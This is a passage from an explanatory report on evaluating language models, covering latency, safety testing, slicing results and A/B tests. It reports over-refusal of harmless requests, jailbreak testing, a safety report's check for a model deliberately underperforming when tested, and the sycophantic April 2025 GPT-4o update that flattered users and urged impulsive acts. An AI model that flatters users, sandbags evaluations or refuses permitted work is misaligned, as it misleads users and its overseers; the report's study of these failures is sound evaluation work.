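Higher effort can make an agent take more steps as well as think longer at each one. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, going from the lowest to the highest level of reasoning raised the average number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. If each call had a 5% chance of being slow, as above, the chance of at least one slow call would rise from 53% to 77%. Turning reasoning off did not always save time. On tasks it could solve either way, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort.

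When effort was raised again, from high to extra high, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73 of 89 terminal tasks, down from 76. It solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort and failed eight that it had solved, but each task ran only once per setting. When Sun and colleagues repeated a different set of tasks four times, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that more effort makes the agent worse, but it shows that a slower setting may bring no visible benefit.

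One proposal is to start at the lowest effort setting and retry at the highest only if an external check finds that the first attempt failed. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the terminal tasks, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the provider's charges by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. The method needs a reliable check, such as a good set of software tests. It also makes the slowest cases slower, because a user whose first attempt fails waits for both attempts. A team should look at the 99th percentile of waiting times before adopting it.

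Sun and colleagues also estimated the cost of waiting, using the average US hourly wage of $33.54. At that wage, waiting for 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second costs the user $1.86. Waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of using GPT-5.6 Terra at every setting they compared on terminal tasks. This probably overstates the cost of waiting for long jobs, since people can do something else while an agent works.

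### A procedure for checking latency

The team should replay a sample of real requests through both models, with the hardware, settings and number of simultaneous users it expects at the busiest hour. Requests should arrive whether or not earlier ones have finished, because a script that waits for each answer before sending the next request will never create a queue. The sample should also keep the natural mix of lengths. In one set of conversation records from Microsoft's Azure service, which Agrawal and colleagues summarize, the median answer had 41 tokens and the 99th percentile was 694.

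Waiting time should be measured on the user's side, because measurements at the server leave out network delays. *LLM Benchmarking Terminology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, also lists failed and cut-off responses as a problem for evaluators. The simplest rule is to count these responses as missing the time limit, because otherwise a system that abandons slow requests will look fast.

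For each model, the report should give the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of time to first token, time to first visible word and total time. It should also give the longest pause within an answer. A 99th percentile from 100 requests depends on one or two slow answers, so a test needs at least a few thousand requests. The report should also show the distribution of answer lengths, including hidden reasoning. If one model is slower only because it writes more, an instruction to be brief may solve the problem. If it also takes longer per token, the team may need faster hardware or a quantized version, which can change some answers. The team should test quality again after any of these changes.

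Finally, the team should compare quality at an equal time limit, using the best effort setting for each model that meets it. Suppose an answer is useless after 10 seconds, B still wins 56% of the comparisons in which both models finish, and one model's lateness does not depend on the other's. Both finish in 66.5% of cases, only B in 3.5%, only A in 28.5% and neither in 1.5%. If an answer that arrives in time beats one that does not, and cases with no answer count as ties, B's win rate is

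$$0.665\times0.56+0.035+0.015\times0.5=0.415$$

B's win rate therefore falls from 56% to about 41%. A late answer still has some value for users who read the text as it appears, so for them the team can show judges what each model had written after 10 seconds and ask which they prefer.

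## Checking safety

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with fraud, weapons and the like, and that training can fail in two opposite ways. Harmful compliance means answering a request that the model should refuse. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer, because it resembles a harmful one. Perplexity doesn't measure either failure, and although a win rate can reflect both, it mixes them with everything else that judges like or dislike.

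### Two opposite failures

Suppose Models A and B each receive 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look similar. The results are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 25 |
| Harmless requests refused | 80 | 30 |
| All requests refused | 1,070 (53.5%) | 1,005 (50.3%) |
| All mistakes | 90 (4.5%) | 55 (2.8%) |

B answers more harmful requests than A and refuses fewer harmless ones. Either change would lower its overall refusal rate, which is about 3 points below A's, so the rate alone can't distinguish between them. A model that refused half of all requests at random would have almost the same refusal rate as B, and it would answer about 500 of the harmful requests.

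Adding up the mistakes doesn't solve the problem, because the total treats a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. B gives 15 more harmful answers than A and 50 fewer unnecessary refusals. It therefore makes 35 fewer mistakes and would get a better combined score, although it answers 2.5 times as many harmful requests. B is better only if a harmful answer does less than 3.3 times as much damage as an unnecessary refusal.

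The break-even ratio also depends on how common each kind of request is. If a service receives 20 harmless lookalikes for every harmful request, B would avoid 1,000 unnecessary refusals while giving the same 15 extra harmful answers, and the ratio would be 67. A company might accept that exchange for rude jokes but not for instructions on making a nerve agent, so it needs to count different kinds of harm separately.

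B's rate of harmful compliance is 1.5 points higher than A's, with a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 2.65 points. B is therefore probably worse on this measure, but the increase could be slight or large. The reduction in over-refusal is clearer, at 5 points with an interval of about 3 to 7.

### Failures too rare to show up

A model that answers none of the 1,000 harmful requests may still answer some in service. If its true rate of harmful compliance is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

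$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 harmful requests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. Lowering the limit to 0.03% takes about 10,000 requests without a failure.

The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, each tried once. People who want a harmful answer can try again, and models do not always respond the same way. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched logs of real conversations and found many pairs of nearly identical prompts, some exact duplicates, that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 45% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

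A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. A model's low failure rate on plainly worded requests is weak evidence that it will resist jailbreaks, so evaluators test jailbreaks separately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on how much harmful content the safeguards cover and another on how well they withstand attacks.

### Partial refusals and grading errors

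The discussion so far has treated each answer as either a refusal or not, but many fall in between. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a judge model grade refusals from 1 to 5. A direct answer gets 1, a hedged or partial one gets 2, and a clear refusal with little explanation or useful substitute gets 3. This works well for over-refusal, where the user's loss depends on how much help is missing. It works less well for harmful compliance, because an answer can begin with an apology and still include the one detail that makes an attack possible. For harmful requests, the grader should assess what someone could do with the answer.

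Judge models can rate unsafe answers as acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for ways to run an advertising campaign with a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, without permission. Two models refused the request in English but answered it in full in Telugu. One of them gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge model rated that answer acceptable because it discussed ethics.

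Automatic judges can disagree even about whether an answer is a refusal. Kireyev used two, and they agreed on only 89% of the answers that both labelled. Grading errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of proper refusals. It would report about 19 harmful answers for A and 32 for B, so B would seem to answer only 1.7 times as many harmful requests as A instead of 2.5 times. More than half of A's reported failures would actually be proper refusals.

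### Refusals in preference votes

Users rarely vote for a refusal. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers from Chatbot Arena by hand, trained a classifier on them and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

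Some of this penalty is deserved. A moderation filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals, and these included harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But refusals of flagged prompts still won only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for unflagged prompts. The person who made the request also judges the response, so a vote against refusing a harmful request is not evidence that the model should have answered.

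Refusals alone would probably not explain a lead as large as Model B's. After adjusting for factors such as the models involved and answer length, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 points and raises the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, each refusal lowers a model's expected score by about 0.35 of a win. To turn an even contest into a 56% win rate for B, A's refusal rate would have to be about 17 percentage points higher than B's. Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. The larger risk is that preference tuning on such votes rewards a model for answering almost anything, including the few requests it should refuse.

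The penalty also depends on the judge. A second paper by Pasch, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), had two judge models decide the same comparisons. The table shows how ethical refusals did, and the last column counts ties as half a win.

| Judge | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 34.5% |

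Pasch emphasizes that refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. This ratio overstates the difference, because refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users, and the main difference was that GPT-4o's verdicts included fewer ties. But even when ties count as half a win, refusals' win rate is 12 points higher with GPT-4o. A team that switches from human voters to a judge model could therefore see a cautious model's win rate rise although the model has not changed.

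Newer evidence suggests that the effect of refusals on users varies by model and dataset. Kireyev compared what users did after a model refused a risky prompt with what they did after it answered a very similar one. In 7 of 13 combinations of model and dataset, a refusal lowered the chance that users would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect, including GPT-4.1-mini, which had an estimated drop of 0.2 points. Sending another message isn't always a good sign, though, because some users are retrying the refused request.

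The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge it. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with hallucinated answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether people found its behaviour ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. A team can therefore reduce the penalty for refusing by improving how a model refuses, without making it answer more harmful requests.

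### Clinicians' choices and their safety ratings

Safety involves more than refusing harmful requests. In medicine, the request is usually legitimate and the danger lies in the advice. In the comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues collected, the model clinicians preferred most also had the highest failure rate for harmlessness in the paper's table, 18.0%. The second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2% of its ratings.

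Within pairs, however, preference and safety agreed much better. In about 5,160 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians chose the more harmless answer 54.0% of the time and the less harmless one 4.0% of the time, and the rest were ties. So when the two ratings differed, clinicians picked the safer answer about 93% of the time. This probably overstates their ability to spot danger, since the same person made the choice and gave the ratings, and liking an answer may have raised its rating.

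A model can still win often and fail often, because an answer rated −1 may beat one rated −2.

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices, using a pseudo-R², where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect prediction. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, slightly more than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.551. Whether an answer refused or escalated the case had almost no predictive value. All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the two main figures, so the qualities overlap a great deal. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous. The small difference between 0.588 and 0.551 is therefore weak evidence that clinicians put style before safety.

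The comparison between models has more serious weaknesses. The models were tested on different cases, and only those that can process images were given electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference rank and failure rate, but the rank correlation for the 12 models in its own table is about 0.06, so the two are almost unrelated. Another table gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. Both are higher than any model's rate in the first table, so the two tables must count failures differently.

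The differences between specialties are too large for these problems to explain entirely. Clinicians marked 89.9% of the answers about ECGs as inaccurate or harmful, compared with 38.2% in pathology and 0.5% in endocrinology. General surgery had no failures, but it had only 41 answers, so by the formula above its true failure rate could be as high as about 7%.

To combine the two kinds of evidence, Elhassan and colleagues reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer as more accurate or less harmful and recalculated the ranking, which changed the order of the models. But the new ranking is still relative, so a buyer still needs the failure rates to know how often a model gives harmful advice.

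### Preference tuning and safety

The effect of preference tuning depends on which part of safety a team measures. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on a popular dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied one of two preference-tuning methods. On average, results on an ethics test improved by 31%, but truthfulness fell by 25%, stereotypical bias rose by 150% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxic language hardly changed.

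Two of these results may both come from a greater tendency to say yes. The ethics test asked whether certain actions were immoral, and the right answer was always yes. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with stereotypes, and each yes counted as bias. A model that said yes more often would therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that tuning made the models more inclined to flatter users by agreeing with them. Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness came from the first stage of tuning, before the models learned from comparisons.

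These models are now very old, and the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Developers also no longer have to rely on general preferences to control refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, for example, rewards a model on harmless prompts with the average of two scores, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

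A safety score can also improve simply because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this happens. It combined each chat model's results on 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on safety benchmarks.

Two of those tests measured alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena and 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a judge model grades. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Preference scores were therefore much like another test of general ability, and a developer could raise them by training a larger model without working on safety.

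An improvement in a safety score can still be worthwhile when the score correlates highly with general capability. A more capable model may refuse fewer harmless requests because it understands that killing a computer process hurts nobody, and users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation matters more when a developer claims that a new safety method worked, because the model might have improved just as much without the method. Ren and colleagues also compared models of very different sizes, so their figures are a poor guide to differences between two versions of the same model.

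Greater ability can also make harmful compliance worse. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if used maliciously. If B is better at chemistry than A, its 25 harmful answers may be more dangerous than 25 from A. A count doesn't show this difference, so someone with the right expertise should judge how much practical help each answer gives.

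### A procedure for checking safety

The team should first list the kinds of harm that matter for its product and write harmful requests for each. It should pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, so that a model cannot do well just by refusing requests that contain certain words. A bank might pair a request for a convincing phishing email with a question about how to recognize one. Some of the harmful requests should use known jailbreaks or another language that customers speak.

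The team should test both models with the instructions, filters and settings they will have in service, since a filter may stop an answer that the model alone would give. For the most serious kinds of harm, the team should run each request many times and report both the average rate of harmful answers and the number of requests that got at least one. The team should still test many different requests.

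People should read every answer that the judge model marks as harmful and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote each one. In the invented test, the judge described above would flag about 51 of the two models' answers to harmful requests, few enough for one person to read in a day. The sample of unflagged answers needs to be larger, because the judge will have missed harmful help in only a handful of them.

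The report should give rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal separately for each kind of harm, with the number of requests and a confidence interval. If a model had no failures, the report should state the highest failure rate the test could not rule out. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control separately, rather than relying on one overall safety score. It also has a section on whether the model might recognize a test and deliberately underperform.

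Finally, the team should list the harmful requests that B answered and A refused. If B answered the same 10 as A and 15 more, those 15 may have something in common, such as a fictional setting or a claim to be a doctor. Further training might fix this, but the team would then have to retest with new harmful requests and with the harmless lookalikes, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests with fictional settings may also start refusing harmless requests from novelists. If the 15 have nothing in common, the team has to decide whether the higher rate is acceptable, preferably using a limit it set before the test.

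## Breaking results down by topic, language and kind of user

Model B's invented win rate of 56% combines three kinds of comparison with very different results:

| Slice | Comparisons | B preferred | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 1,400 | 840 | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Languages other than English | 400 | 200 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| Medical questions | 200 | 80 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

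Judges preferred B in general conversation, had no clear preference in other languages and preferred A on medical questions. The overall figure mostly reflects general conversation because that makes up 70% of the test. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gets 80% medical questions and 10% of each other kind. If the win rates for each kind of question stayed the same, B's win rate there would be 0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 43%, and the hospital would have good reason to keep A.

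The 40% doesn't show why judges preferred A. B's medical answers might contain more errors or just be too long, so the team should also check how many of them are wrong or harmful. Even "medical" may be too broad a category, since the share of answers that clinicians rated as failing ranged from under 1% in endocrinology to almost 90% for ECGs.

### Simpson's paradox

An overall score can also rank two models in the wrong order. In another invented example, Model X and Model Y each answer 1,000 questions:

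| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 810 of 900 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 84% |
| Model Y | 470 of 500 (94%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 67% |

Model Y is better than model X on both easy and hard questions, but X's overall score is 17 points higher because 90% of its questions were easy, compared with half of Y's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If both models had answered the same mix of questions, Y would have scored 67% against X's 60% with half of them easy, and 88.6% against 84% with 90% easy.

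The paradox can't occur when both models answer the same questions and every question counts, so it doesn't affect the comparison of A and B. It is a risk with records of live use, where a company that sends its hardest requests to its strongest model may find that this model fails most often. Abstentions can cause the same problem if accuracy counts only attempted questions, because a model that declines hard questions is scored on an easy mix, like X.

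The best remedy is to give both models the same questions. If that is impossible, the evaluator can score each model on every slice and then average the slice scores, using the same weights for both models. This corrects only for differences that the slices capture. If Y's hard questions were harder than X's, the corrected comparison would still be unfair to Y.

### Choosing slices in advance

A team should write down its slices before it sees any results. It needs slices for the most common requests and for those where a mistake would do the most harm, even if the harmful ones are as rare as medical questions are here. It should also cover areas where models are often weaker, such as rare subjects, long conversations and languages with little training text. French, for example, made up only 0.16% of Llama 2's training text, as Termignon and colleagues point out.

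Some slices should cover users who are less able to notice a mistake or recover from it, such as children or people in a crisis. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested did worse for users with less formal education, weaker English or both. The gap was largest for people with both, so looking at education and English separately would have understated it. Those models are out of date, but the check is still useful. A team rarely knows how much education its users have, but it can rewrite its test questions in less fluent English and see whether the answers get worse.

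ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is a good example of a test designed to be broken down by state, language and type of question. ISD, a research organization that works against extremism, tested six models on questions about US elections. For each of ten states, it wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five based on past controversies or disputed claims, all in both English and Spanish, for a total of 400 responses per model. It chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or might soon change. This is a sensible way to look for errors, but the average over those states would be a poor estimate of the national error rate.

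### Weak groups that nobody has labelled

A team can break results down only by attributes it has recorded, and failures do not always match those attributes, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes in a discussion of medical images. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A category contains distinct groups that nobody has labelled, and a model may do badly on one of them while its average looks good.

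A clear example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC, which here measures how well it separates images with a collapsed lung from images without one, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. This didn't show in the overall score because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had drains.

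Reading through the model's errors revealed the drains, but this method relies on someone spotting the pattern, and a rare group is easy to miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling more detailed groups in advance. A model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the difference came to a few cases, but it was statistically significant. Detailed labelling takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal a group that nobody thought of.

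A computer can do part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the X-rays by the model's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. Only 17% of the collapsed lungs in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a radiologist comparing them would probably have noticed the difference. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the groups they already knew about. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such searches fail. Training teaches a model to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how an image was taken, so its internal features may not show them even when they cause errors.

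For language models, an evaluator can group the prompts instead. Jung and colleagues had a small language model describe the topic of each LMArena prompt in a few words, then clustered the descriptions into 400 groups. They combined these into 53 broader categories with the help of a larger model and some manual corrections. Using more groups makes each one more specific but leaves fewer votes in it. A team can sort its own test prompts this way, compare the models' error rates in each group and read the answers in the groups with the highest rates.

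### Rankings by topic and language

Jung and colleagues compared the ranking of models in each of the 53 categories with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance, but it was 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. How useful the overall ranking is to a buyer therefore depends on what they plan to use the model for.

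In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue that the differences between languages are so large that a single ranking represents hardly anyone. They used about 89,000 Arena votes that had a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 others to groups of at least 50 votes that shared a language, language family, type of task or a combination of these.

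A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the winning answer a high enough chance of winning, such as 65%. One method for finding a small set of rankings that covers most votes is to pick the ranking that covers the most, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. The global ranking covered 21% of the votes, while five rankings together covered over 96%. The five rankings in one such set came from votes in Thai, creative tasks in Dutch, mathematics in Japanese, programming in Arabic and specialist questions in Romanian.

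Chance alone could produce almost the same figure, so it doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different preferences. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it. Suppose the five rankings were random, with such large gaps between the ratings that each ranking was nearly certain about every pair of models. Each would be right about half of the votes, so about 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of the votes would match at least one of the five.

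Small groups of votes tend to produce rankings like these. In a group of 50 votes on 52 models, each model appears about twice on average, so its rating is largely luck and the gaps between ratings can be huge. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. But they found that language groups produced larger gaps than random groups of votes, which is evidence of a real effect if the random groups were equally small. A more convincing test would fit the rankings to some of the votes and predict the rest.

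Two of the paper's other figures also make the global ranking look worse than it is. The paper reports that 72% of the votes with a winner ("nearly two-thirds" in the abstract) cancel out, because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. By that measure, 88% of Model B's 2,000 comparisons cancel out, because its 880 losses offset 880 of its wins, yet its lead is too large to be luck. The paper also gives the top model only a 53% chance of beating the 50th, which is 50 points behind, but the standard Elo formula gives 57%.

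Some of the differences are still too large to ignore. Grok 4 was third in the global ranking but last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. A firm with Arabic-speaking customers should therefore not rely on the global ranking. But it should also check how many votes a language ranking uses and which models voters compared. In the Italian votes on creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat a model from Amazon. The Bradley-Terry model ranked all four, even though nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

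One solution is to collect more votes in the language. Most of the data on compar:IA, the French government's site, is in French, compared with 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open collection of chatbot conversations. But sites also differ in topic. About 32% of the prompts on compar:IA concern science, technology or education, possibly because schools use it a lot, while programming and AI development dominate on LMArena. A model could therefore rank differently on the two sites because of language or topic.

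### Chatbots' answers to voting questions

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions that voters often search for. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the chatbots' October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. But the rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven chatbots gave equally many answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall figure is a poor estimate of the risk for someone who uses just one of them.

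The chatbots also gave no usable answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Measuring only the error rate could make the chatbots look better in Spanish. If 10% of the answers they gave in each language were wrong, the error rate across all questions would be 6.8% in Spanish and 8.6% in English, although Spanish speakers would get fewer correct answers. The team should therefore break down both abstentions and errors by slice.

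Other election tests found quite different rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. Across all the questions in Gardner's report, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. These tests used different questions and counted different faults, so their rates are not comparable. A team comparing its two models should use the same questions and the same definition of an error for both.

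### How many comparisons a slice needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a shift of *d* from a win rate of 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{d^2}$$

comparisons in that slice. For a shift of 5 points, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 780. A shift of 10 points takes about 200 comparisons, so Model B's medical slice is only just large enough to detect one.

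The 400 comparisons in other languages are enough to reliably detect a shift of about 7 points or more. B's 50% win rate in those languages is therefore weak evidence that it is as good as A, since the true rate could easily be 46%. If the comparisons are split equally among eight languages, each language has only 50, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

If 10% of requests are medical, a random sample needs about 7,800 comparisons to include 780 medical ones. The team can get by with far fewer comparisons if it collects extra medical ones and then gives the slice its normal 10% weight in the overall win rate. It should also decide in advance where to count a medical question in Spanish, because it belongs to two of B's slices.

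### False alarms

The more slices a team tests, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. If two models are equally good on all 20 independent slices, and the team tests each slice at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of slices. If A and B were equally good on medical questions, a result as far from 50% as B's 40% would occur about 0.5% of the time. With the three slices in the table, the limit is 1.7%, so B's loss is significant. If the team had looked through 20 slices and picked out the worst, the limit would be 0.25% and the same loss would not be significant.

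B's win rate is 40% on medical questions and 57.8% on all others. This gap of 17.8 points is 4.8 times its standard error, which is significant even with 20 slices. But the hospital needs to know whether B is worse than A on medical questions, and the evidence for that is weaker.

Jung and colleagues similarly compared each model's win rate in one category with its win rate in the others. The largest gap, more than eight times its standard error, was for Minimax-m1 in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses. With 53 models and 53 categories, about 2,800 comparisons are possible, and the limit corrected for that many would be about 4.3 standard errors, so this result is very unlikely to be luck. The model's gap of 4.16 standard errors in advanced number theory is less certain, because the limit would be about 4.7 if the gap was found by searching all 400 narrow topics for every model.

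A team can also pool information across slices, as Jung and colleagues did by adjusting the win rates of small categories. A simple way to do this is to add 100 imaginary comparisons to every slice, with B winning 56 of them to match its overall win rate. B's medical win rate then becomes (80 + 56)/300, or 45%, while its win rate in a slice where it won three of ten comparisons rises from 30% to 54%. This prevents overreaction to tiny samples, but it can also hide a real loss in a small slice. Where mistakes are dangerous, the team should also report the unadjusted figure.

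The most reliable remedy is to test the suspicious slice again with new prompts. If B's true win rate on medical questions is 40%, another 200 comparisons have about an 80% chance of confirming the loss. If it is 45%, the team needs about 780 comparisons for the same chance. The second result will often be less extreme, as happens when a team retests the best of many checkpoints. The team should retest medical questions even if the first result did not pass the corrected limit, because a missed loss could harm patients and a false alarm only leads to one more test.

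## Testing whether users are better off

The tests described so far examine a model's answers, but a team also needs to know whether those answers help users. Users' choices and comments show what they like and what they believe has helped, but not what actually did. A programmer may prefer a coding assistant, report that it saves an hour a day and still finish no earlier. The team has to compare finished work with and without the assistant to find out.

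### A/B tests and the Bing fault

Companies usually study live users with an A/B test, which randomly assigns each person to one of two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the product. The company still has to choose which behaviour to measure, and a poor choice can make the worse version look better.

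*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more useful than the search results. Bing's executives tracked progress by revenue and Bing's share of all queries, so a team that judged the experiment only by those measures would have kept the bug.

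To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a period of use that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The design of the test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether users are better off. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because more may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. Bing made sessions per user a key measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

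The same split works for a chatbot. In an invented example, worse answers raise messages per conversation from 4 to 5 and lower conversations per user from 10 to 9 a month. Monthly messages per user rise from 40 to 45, so usage seems to have grown by 12.5% although people are coming back less often.

Worse quality can take weeks to reduce return visits. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 2011 experiment that deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million search users results from an older, worse ranking program for 47 days. Their sessions per user rose for three days and then declined, but the total was not significantly below the other group's for almost two weeks, so a one-week test would have missed the loss. The share of successful searches, in which the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more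 than 30 seconds, fell immediately.

So return visits did eventually track quality, at least in search. But users who had seen clearly worse results also started giving the search engine easier tasks, such as finding the home page of a well-known site. Their click rate recovered, although the ranking was as bad as before. A team that measures success over several weeks should therefore check whether people are still attempting the same kinds of task.

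People searching for a web page usually know whether they have found it. Someone who asks a chatbot for personal or medical advice may never discover that the answer was bad, so a return visit is weaker evidence that the advice helped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

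The update combined several changes, including new ways to incorporate user feedback, more use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked good separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage came from the ratings.

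Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, including the tests of behaviour. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

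OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague unease against two sets of good results. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which flattery can improve. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs ratings, so a good thumbs score in the test was not independent evidence that the model had improved.

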